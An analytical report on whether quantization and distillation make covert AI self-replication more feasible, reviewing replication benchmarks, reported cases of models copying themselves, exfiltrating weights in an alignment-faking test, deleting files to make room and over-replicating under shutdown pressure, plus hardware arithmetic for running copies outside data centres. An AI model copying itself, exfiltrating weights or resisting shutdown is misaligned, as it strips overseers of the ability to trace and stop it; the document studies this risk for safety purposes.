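# How quantization and distillation change the feasibility of covert AI self-copying

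## How a model copies itself and why its size matters

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model. A model self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. This worries safety researchers because copies running in places unknown to the model's developers are hard to trace and switch off.

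The size of the most capable models has so far given some protection against covert self-copying. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some frontier models, the most capable of their day, may have more than 5 trillion parameters. A model that large has to run in a data centre, where its developer can watch it and shut it down. Smaller models don't need a data centre, and they are improving quickly. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. If capable models keep shrinking, does it become easier for one to copy itself covertly, and for which models? The parties who might notice are the developer, the owner of the machine that hosts the copy, and the authorities.

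### What a working copy consists of

A model's weights need three other components to act on a computer. The first is an inference runtime, a program that loads the weights and computes the model's output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The second is a harness, a program that lets the model issue commands, read the results and continue. The third is a prompt, the written instructions the model starts from.

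*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, counts a replication as successful only once the copy on the new machine answers requests. This report uses "replica" in the same sense, because a weights file does nothing on a machine that cannot run it.

The weights make up most of the data in a copy. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied has 122 billion parameters, and its weights came to about 119 gigabytes (GB). A harness and a prompt are tiny by comparison. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) points out that a self-spreading program could carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. Downloading is possible only for models whose weights are already public.

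Setting up one replica is also less than surviving in the wild. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), break the task into four needs:

- resources, meaning money or computing power to pay for new copies;
- the model's own weights;
- computers on which to install and run them;
- persistence, meaning continued access to those computers over long periods.

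A model's footprint is the storage, memory and hardware it needs to move and run, and it affects all four. A smaller model is faster to transfer and can run on more machines, including ones that cost less to rent. The link to persistence is weaker. A program that uses less of a machine may be easier to overlook, but the machine's owner could still notice it.

### How large the file is

The size of the weights follows from two numbers:

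bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight. A model with 27 billion parameters then takes 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. The same formula gives the bits per weight when the model's size is known. Air and colleagues report 119 GB for a model with 122 billion parameters, which is just under 8 bits per weight. At 16 bits, the model would have taken 244 GB, more than the 160 GB of memory on the two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that ran it.

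There are two ways to make the product smaller, and each acts on a different factor.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a small set of values. The number of parameters stays the same, but at 4 bits the 27-billion-parameter model shrinks from 54 GB to 13.5 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own, smaller set of weights and learns to do much of what the teacher does.

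Quantization produces a coarser version of the same model, while distillation produces a different model, the student. A system that distilled itself and sent out the student would have produced something closer to an offspring than a copy.

### Why memory sets the speed

A computer running an ordinary ("dense") model reads all of the model's weights to produce each token. The weights have to be in working memory, close to the processor, because a disk is too slow to read in full several times a second.

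Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token, for a dense model on a single device with short texts, as the larger of two quantities:

time per token = max(bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory can deliver each second. Batch size is the number of requests the machine handles together. The first quantity is the time it takes to read the weights, and the second is the time it takes to do the sums, at two operations per weight. A company with thousands of users fills its batches, so that one pass through the weights serves many people. A lone replica working on one task has a batch of one, and then reading almost always takes longer than calculating. That gives a simple ceiling:

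tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An ordinary desktop or server processor reads about 50 GB a second from main memory and performs about a trillion operations a second, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). At 16 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model has to read 54 GB of weights for each token, so it can produce at most a little under one token a second. At 4 bits the limit rises to 3.7. The arithmetic takes only about a twentieth of a second per token, so most of the time is spent loading weights. An agent whose job took 10,000 tokens would need at least three hours at 16 bits and 45 minutes at 4. Smaller models can run faster even on weaker hardware. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a current flagship phone at about 19 tokens a second.

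These are upper bounds, and real machines fall short of them by varying amounts. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) gathers published timings in which 4-bit weights made generation 1.35 to 2.12 times faster than 16-bit weights at a batch size of one, whereas the byte count alone would suggest four times. Some of the work does not shrink with the weights, such as converting the compressed weights back and reading the stored record of the conversation so far.

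For a single replica, an expensive data-centre GPU is also less of an improvement over cheap hardware than its specifications suggest. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Nvidia's modest L4 card reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth. The far faster H100 reached only 27%, because it repeatedly sat idle until the main processor sent it more work.

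If the weights do not fit in memory, the machine can stream the remainder from storage. *LazyWeights* (2026), a study of models on small devices, adds a term for this to the time per token, equal to the bytes streamed divided by the speed of the storage. That term soon becomes much larger than the rest. If 10 GB of a model had to come off a drive delivering 1 GB a second, every token would take an extra ten seconds.

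Several machines can also share the weights, each holding a part. This helps a large model fit, but outside a data centre it rarely makes the model faster. The machines have to exchange intermediate results, and Erdil counts four exchanges per layer when every layer is split across all the machines, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 per token. Erdil assumes that a message between neighbouring GPUs in a data centre takes about a microsecond. Over a home network, where a millisecond is more realistic, the exchanges would add about a third of a second to each token. Giving each machine its own run of layers reduces the traffic, but the machines then work in turn, so a single stream of text gets no faster.

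### Mixture of experts

In a common design called a mixture of experts, a model's speed depends less on its total size. The layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, has 256 experts for its router to choose from, according to *Tying the Loop* (2026). *MoE-Spec* (2026) reports that the machine reads only the selected experts from memory for a single token. It still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

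Such a model therefore has two sizes. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) states that total parameters determine how much memory a model takes up, and active parameters influence how much computing each token requires. Developers often put both numbers in the model's name. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters in total and uses 22 billion for each token.

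OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. If every weight took 4 bits, the model would occupy about 10.5 GB of memory but read only 1.8 GB per token. On the 50-GB-a-second processor above, its ceiling would be about 28 tokens a second, compared with about 5 for a dense model of the same size. This suits a machine with plenty of slow memory, such as an ordinary server without a GPU, but doesn't help a device with too little memory to hold the model.

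### Three situations that the debate mixes up

"AI self-replication" can mean quite different events, and a smaller footprint does not help all of them equally.

To escape from its developer, a frontier model would first have to exfiltrate its weights, which means moving them without permission. These weights are secret and kept in a guarded data centre. The model would then need somewhere to run. A model with five trillion parameters takes up 10,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it takes up 2,500 GB, which would still fill more than thirty GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Air and colleagues list both obstacles but add that neither is fixed, since a capable system might use distillation, more efficient inference software or a substitute model to get by with less. That is a fair point about the hardware, but a distilled or substitute model is no longer the frontier model, and it may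 well be less capable.

Another case is an open-weight model that spreads after its release, which doesn't require stealing the weights. An early definition of autonomous replication, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), excludes the ability to escape from a developer so that the test is still useful when the weights have already leaked. An open-weight model's weights are public from the first day. The developer also can't shut the model down because, as Nolan writes, no company controls where these models run. All the hardware limits described above still apply, but to a much smaller file.

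A person can also launch a self-spreading program on purpose. Programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human input are called worms, and they are much older than language models. The person picks the model and the harness, writes a prompt telling the model to spread, and supplies the first machine. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered criminals with AI agents a bigger concern than a rogue AI acting on its own. Air and colleagues note that every model that copied its own weights in their tests is publicly available.

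The meaning of "covert" depends on the situation. A frontier model would have to evade its own developer, which has good reason to watch it and the equipment to do so. An open-weight model or a worm has no developer watching it, so it only has to avoid being noticed by the machines' owners and the authorities. With a worm, one person also knows about it from the start, and the police can look for that person.

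### Being able to and trying to

Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability, whether a system can succeed if it tries, and propensity, whether it seeks to replicate. For a model acting on its own initiative, the chance of a replica is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries, so if either is close to zero, a replica is very unlikely.

In most experiments, researchers tell the model to copy itself, so the results measure capability. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate under instruction is not the same as a high risk, and instead tests more than 20 agents in realistic working conditions. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models in that study attempted replication when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and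 colleagues with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. After being trained on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model exfiltrated its weights within the test in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

AISI, however, found that no model in its evaluations tried to replicate spontaneously, a finding that Air and colleagues also report. The announcement of AISI's *RepliBench* had nevertheless suggested that the main barriers might be models' capabilities more than their motivations. These results can be reconciled because the reported attempts came in situations that researchers had built to provoke them. Propensity therefore seems to depend heavily on circumstances, and a single figure for "how often models try" would mean little.

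Shrinking a model makes an attempt at self-copying more likely to succeed, but it doesn't change how likely the model is to try unless compression also alters its behaviour. When a person deliberately launches a worm, that person supplies the intention, and the model's own propensity matters only to the extent that it refuses. Air and colleagues found that some of their models refused often, but not consistently. Of the three situations, a deliberately launched worm is the one where lower hardware requirements increase risk most directly.

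## The first replication tests and the company rules built on them

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran the first systematic tests of whether language models could copy themselves. The models in those tests are long out of date, but AI companies wrote safety rules with such tests in mind. Both the tests and the rules rest on assumptions about model size and hardware that may not hold for smaller models.

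### Testing the skills one by one

The earliest of these studies, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, came from the research group METR, then called ARC Evals. METR built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack. The agents finished only the easiest ones. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. METR concluded that its agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild, but it did not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models.

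One of METR's tasks was to install GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on a rented server. GPT-J stood in for the models that ran the agents, GPT-4 and Claude. METR could send requests to those models but did not have their weights, so its agents could not have copied themselves even if they had been skilled enough. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later used a stand-in of similar size, Mistral-7B. The agents in these early tests therefore never had to move or run a model as large as their own.

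In 2025 AISI published *RepliBench*, which has 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI ran five frontier models on it and scored them by "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 with the hardest variants of the tasks.

Pass@10 is a generous measure. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per attempt gives a 50% chance of at least one success in ten, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. This suits a safety test, which should catch rare successes, but a model trying to copy itself covertly can't count on nine failures going unnoticed.

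The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and exfiltrate weights past simple security. They failed in three places:

- Every model failed an identity check of the kind that banks and payment companies use.
- Models struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably on new machines.
- They also struggled to get weights past more realistic defences.

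AISI expected the identity check to become easier to pass soon, because image generators had improved since the test. Even in 2025, these barriers did not apply equally to every model. An open-weight model does not need to copy its weights out secretly, because anyone can download them. A model small enough for ordinary computers may also avoid the identity check, since it may not need to rent a server, but it would then need access to somebody else's machine. Keeping a copy running is the only one of the three difficulties that remains for models of every size.

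AISI cautioned that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate, but that passing them all doesn't prove it can combine them. The scores may also understate what the models could do, because some models claimed to have finished tasks without taking any action, and others refused after recognizing that their environment was simulated.

### Copying the whole model

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole self-copying process at once. They gave 32 open-weight models ten attempts each to create a running copy of themselves, including the weights and the harness. An attempt succeeded only if the copy answered a message. They left out closed models such as OpenAI's because a copy of an agent built on one would still depend on the company's servers, so the company could stop the original and the copy together.

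Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The table gives the success rates Pan and colleagues report for three of them, along with the size of each model's weights, calculated from its parameter count.

| Model | Parameters | Successful attempts | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 123 billion | 70% | 246 GB | 61.5 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.8 billion | 70% | 65.6 GB | 16.4 GB |
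| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 30% | 29.6 GB | 7.4 GB |

Qwen2.5-14B was the smallest model to succeed. It succeeded in three of ten trials (30%), which is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, but the paper's introduction gives 10% for a model of that size. Still, even one success shows that a model this small could copy itself.

The researchers had made the job much easier than it would be outside a test. They told the model where to request a new machine and gave it the credentials. The machine came with a data-centre GPU, an Nvidia A800 with 80 GB of memory. The original and the copy actually ran in two containers, which are isolated environments, on one physical server, so the weights never crossed the internet. The experiment shows that these models could install and start themselves on hardware they were given, but it doesn't show whether they could have found such hardware,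 broken into it or escaped notice there.

Quantization already played a part in these results, since Mistral Large, one of the two best performers, almost certainly copied itself in compressed form. At 16 bits, it would have needed three times the memory of the target's only GPU, but at 4 bits its weights would have fitted with room to spare. One of the commands the researchers recorded for it also includes a file name containing "gptq", a common quantization method.

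Larger models generally did better, but Qwen2.5-32B matched a model almost four times as large. Success rates rose with scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models (the correlation was 0.69), and no model that averaged below 39 on it succeeded. If replication depends on general ability, smaller models will become capable of it as they improve.

Pan and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen2.5-72B, in harsher conditions. When the target had too little disk space, the model deleted files there to make room. This is hardly covert, since an owner is likely to notice that the files are gone. A smaller copy would make such deletions less necessary.

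OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues replied that the companies had probably failed to bring out their models' full abilities and had published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check. That may be right, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, while the models tested at Fudan received their credentials in the instructions, so the same model could do badly on OpenAI's tests and well on Fudan's.

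### Copying without being told to

The models at Fudan mostly copied themselves because the researchers asked them to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory looked for copying that nobody had requested. The team ran agents built on 21 models, each as a service in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts and stops copies of services across a group of machines.

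In the first scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. The instructions never mentioned copying. The researchers recorded an "overuse rate", the share of trials in which an agent created more copies than the task needed. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in all ten trials. Qwen2.5-72B made more than it needed every time, averaging 6.6 copies per trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two each time, which was never more than it needed.

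In the second scenario, an automatic process was gradually shutting down the agent's service, and the agent had to keep it available. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. This reversed their order in the first scenario, so a model's restraint in one scenario did not predict its restraint in the other.

These results are weak evidence about whether AI agents could or would escape by moving their weights to a stranger's machine. Adding copies is the normal response to a heavy workload, and the operator had given the agents permission to do it. The copies stayed inside the operator's cluster, where the operator could list and delete them. For closed models such as Claude, the copies held only the agent program and its settings, not the weights, and still sent their requests to the company's servers.

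Another weakness of the second scenario is that the researchers counted the task as complete only when the agent set up a new deployment outside the one being shut down, so an agent that "escaped" had done what its instructions required. The Shanghai team defends the set-up by arguing that many small developers give agents direct control of a cluster with few safeguards. That is a good reason to worry about runaway computing bills and unstable services, but a weaker reason to worry about a model hiding from its owner.

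Some of the differences are also very small. When the team told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use any cluster resources, the model copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine. When the team also threatened to replace it if it failed, it copied itself in three trials, and the number of trials in which it made too many copies rose from none to two. The researchers describe this as a sign that pressure to survive can override constraints, but changes of one or two trials in ten could easily be chance.

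In the first scenario, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B never managed to add a copy. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, did so in 80% of trials when it reasoned before acting and in 90% when it didn't, so the improvement didn't require a larger model. Adding a copy took only a single command here, which made the task far easier than the one at Fudan.

### How replication entered and left company rules

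Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that reached certain dangerous capabilities needed "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), a package of stricter protections against misuse and the theft of weights. One of these capabilities was "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", defined as a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, according to commenters who quote the policy in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

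The commenters also objected that the appendix did not contain a settled list of tasks. It said that Anthropic would design the evaluations with advice from ARC Evals, the group behind the 2023 tests. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it later replaced its placeholder tasks, and that one reading of the policy would have required a formal amendment first. The company considers the new tasks a stronger test.

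In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead Anthropic to test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen replication as a provisional threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats, and later came to believe that replication at the level first considered did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, and mentions replication only as an example of another capability that might deserve similar attention.

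Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite, left replication out of its thresholds. It has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one for automated research. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the same four with some wording changes. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for it, neither specific to replication: preset capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than expected, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone.

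Critics focused on the weaker commitments in general. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that an earlier promise to delay development until safeguards were ready had read as unconditional, not dependent on other companies also delaying. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that at the sabotage threshold Anthropic now commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. The original replication trigger required stronger protection.

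The change probably makes little practical difference to how well Anthropic's own weights are protected. The company activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025 because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, and it has promised to keep or improve those protections. Its most capable models therefore already have the security the replication trigger would have required.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, treated self-replication as a critical risk, according to Pan and colleagues. In April 2025, OpenAI made "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a research category in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Research categories cover capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, and the company said it was still developing threat models and evaluations for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates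 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the criteria require the danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

Measurement is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Pan and colleagues had published a test with a clear pass mark a month earlier. Severity is harder to establish, because a working copy does no harm just by existing. OpenAI has not dropped the subject entirely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include a model's "evading the controls of a model developer or user".

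Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover only their own models, and none of the 32 models tested at Fudan came from either company. Even a strict replication threshold in either framework would not have applied to any model that passed the test.

### Five assumptions

The tests and the company rules depend on five assumptions, all of which are more plausible for a very large model than for a small one.

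1. The weights are too big to move unnoticed. A frontier model's weights can run to thousands of gigabytes, and moving that much data out of a guarded data centre takes time and creates traffic that defenders can look for. The Fudan copies never left one server, so they tell us nothing about this.
2. A copy needs data-centre GPUs. Pan and colleagues provided one for each copy, and the Shanghai team gave every open-weight model four. Neither team tried an ordinary computer.
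3. Only frontier models can replicate. AISI tested no others. The success of a 14.8-billion-parameter model at Fudan already counts against this assumption, at least where someone supplies the machine.
4. There is a central point to shut off. A closed model has one, because its copies stop working when the company turns off its servers. A copy that carries its own weights does not depend on those servers.
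5. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, picks out the dangerous ones. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic did a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", which also takes better algorithms into account, had grown fourfold, or when six months of other improvements had built up. Many AI laws use training compute as well. A distilled model could be capable without having used much compute of its own.

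## Quantization: open-weight models released in four bits

Developers used to leave quantization to the people who downloaded their models. Since 2025, several have quantized their models themselves and published the official weights in about four bits. Anyone who downloads one of these models gets the smaller file without needing to know how to quantize it.

### Models that ship in four bits

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), most of their weights take 4.25 bits each. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up about 65 GB, so it fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model takes up 13.7 GB and can run on systems with 16 GB. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model would have taken up 234 GB and the smaller one 42 GB.

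Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, followed with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison noted that its files take 594 GB, compared with 1,030 GB for the earlier Kimi K2. The earlier model's files use about 8 bits per weight, so the new format cut the size by a little under half. A trillion parameters at 16 bits would take 2,000 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a set-up guide for a later model in the series, specifies eight Nvidia H200 GPUs or about 640 GB of GPU memory.

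Four-bit quantization made gpt-oss-20b small enough for a home computer, but Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, still needs a data centre. The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's files at 1,561 GB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the easiest way to run the model is on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight comparable AMD ones. Its developer, Moonshot, recommended 64 or more accelerators when it announced K3. Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100s, at $64 an hour.

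None of these files averages exactly 4 bits per parameter, because the developers kept some parts of each model at higher precision. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists those parts. OpenAI converted the experts of gpt-oss-120b to 4 bits but left the attention layers, the router, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer at 16. Moonshot also left those parts of Kimi K2 Thinking at 16 bits, and DeepSeek put the experts of its four-bit release in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. In the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the attention layers, embeddings and output layer hold only 1.8 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters, but at 16 bits they take up 3.6 GB, about a quarter of the file. This raises the average for the whole model to 5.3 bits per parameter.

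### Rounding a block of weights by hand

To quantize a model, a program splits the weights into small blocks. It divides every weight in a block by a single number, the scale, chosen so that the largest weight lands at the end of a small grid of values. It then rounds the results to the nearest grid points and stores those points with the scale. When the model runs, the inference software multiplies the stored points by the scale a few at a time, so the file never has to return to its full size. A file packed with ordinary compression, by contrast, must be decompressed before use.

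A block of four weights can be quantized to whole numbers from −7 to 7, each of which fits in 4 bits. If the largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Rounded and stored | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.24 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

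No error can exceed half a grid step, which is 0.05 here. But one unusually large weight increases the step for its whole block. If the first weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the step would be 0.40 and −0.24 would be rounded to −0.40.

Smaller blocks limit this damage because an outlier distorts fewer neighbouring weights, but they require more scales. *Four Over Six* (2025) describes two common formats, both with an 8-bit scale per block and a grid that runs from −6 to 6. MXFP4, the format of gpt-oss and Kimi K3, uses blocks of 32 weights, which gives 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and uses 4.5 bits per weight. NVIDIA says the smaller blocks reduce rounding error and improve accuracy.

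The same method fails at 2 bits because it rounds three of the four weights to zero. With a grid of −1, 0 and 1, the scale becomes 0.70 and the block is reconstructed as 0.70, 0, 0, 0.

### Rounding more cleverly

Rounding every weight to its nearest grid point needs no data and takes minutes, but it treats all errors as equally bad, when they matter only through their effect on each layer's output. For example, if the second and third weights in the table always receive equal inputs, their errors of +0.04 and −0.04 cancel, and rounding these two weights does not change the output.

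Two widely used methods exploit this by running sample text through the model. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2023, looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep

‖WX − ŴX‖²

small, where W is a layer's original weights and X is the inputs that the sample text produces. It rounds the weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts those still to come so that they offset the error just made. AWQ, from Lin and colleagues, uses the sample to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less. Neither method retrains the model, and a few hundred samples are enough.

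Developers can also build the rounding into training. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while the training program updates a more precise copy of them, so the model learns values that still work once rounded. Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that reasoning models write very long outputs and that quantization often makes them substantially worse. The company therefore trained K2 Thinking with 4-bit experts during the last phase, after the main training run, and reported all its benchmark scores at 4 bits. For K3, it began earlier, at the first stage of fine-tuning. Nvidia combined this kind of training with distillation for its 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, and its *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation* reports accuracy close to that of the 16-bit version.

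Training arithmetic can also run in 4 bits. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports that a 4-bit benchmark run with gpt-oss-20b finished at a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.335, compared with 3.328 at 16 bits. The 4-bit run needed 5% more steps to reach the target.

A model released in four bits already has most of the size reduction that quantization can provide. Anyone shrinking gpt-oss-20b further starts from 13.7 GB, rather than the 42 GB it would take up at 16 bits.

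### File sizes, and the memory for context

The table applies the size formula to three models. The largest has the dimensions of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | 2.25 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.75 GB |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 186 GB |

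Most consumer graphics cards have between 8 and 32 GB of memory. The 27-billion-parameter model is too large for them at 16 bits, but it fits on many of them at 4 bits and on nearly all of them at 2 bits if the user keeps the context short. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit on any of them at any of these bit widths.

Real files can be considerably larger than the formula suggests. Brieger's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* gives a size of 20.59 GB for a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. That is nearly 6 bits per parameter.

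The weights are also not all that has to fit. A running model keeps a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, and adds to it with every token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, but half of them attend to only the last 128 tokens, so just 12 have a cache that keeps growing with the context. Each of those 12 has 8 key-value heads with 64 numbers per head. Storing keys and values at 2 bytes per number takes 2 × 12 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token, or 3.2 GB at the model's full context of 131,072 tokens. Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink this cache. The cache and weights together take about 17 GB, so a 16-GB machine can hold the model but can't use its full context.

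Developers have also shrunk the cache in other ways. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers share caches and store them in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. At 100,000 tokens, a length that long programming tasks can reach, it takes 0.09 GB instead of 39 GB. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far too big for a home computer, with 552 billion parameters in its main network alone, but some smaller models also limit cache growth. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, the kind whose cache grows.

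### What a model loses at eight and four bits

Quantizing a model to eight bits barely reduces its performance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and none scored significantly worse at 8 bits than at 16.

Quantizing to 4 bits also leaves final scores mostly unchanged. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each quantized with both AWQ and GPTQ. The files shrank by a factor of 3.4, and no agent's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. But the test could easily have missed a moderate loss, because the problems were so hard that even the best agent solved only 14% of them at 16 bits. Its drop to about 11% was just short of statistically significant.

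A quantized model can also make more mistakes while its benchmark score barely changes. In the telecom half of Jang and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the agent could recover. When the researchers counted only successful conversations with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Quantization amplified a weakness the model already had and created hardly any new ones. Qwen-3.6-27B, which rarely called missing tools at 16 bits, was no worse at 4.

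The stricter count is the more relevant one for a covert copy, which can't rely on repeated failures going unnoticed.

How much performance a model loses also depends on the task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3% on tool use and planning workflows but 10 to 15% on real-world applications. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar split, with little change on general tests but a sharp drop on hard mathematics for the small Qwen3-4B at 4 bits. Small errors have more chances to build up in a long chain of reasoning than in a multiple-choice answer. Compression may also alter a model's safety behaviour.

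Still, for a fixed amount of memory, a larger model in fewer bits usually performs better than a smaller model in more bits. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was more accurate, took up less space and ran faster than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

### Below four bits

Below 4 bits, the harm from quantization depends much more on the model's size. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that AWQ at 3 bits cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 17.5% to 4.5%, while a 14-billion-parameter model lost 4% on average. The smaller model's reasoning also doubled in length, from 19,100 tokens to 38,800. Going from 4 bits to 3 can make each token at most a third faster, so the 3-bit version would have been slower overall.

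Better quantization methods recover some of the lost performance. In *Right On Q* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 67.6 on nine tests at 16 bits. Plain GPTQ reduced that to 16.1 at 3 bits and 2.5 at 2 bits, leaving the model unusable. The best method, which retrains the quantized model on its own outputs, reached 60.8 at 3 bits and 45.2 at 2 bits.

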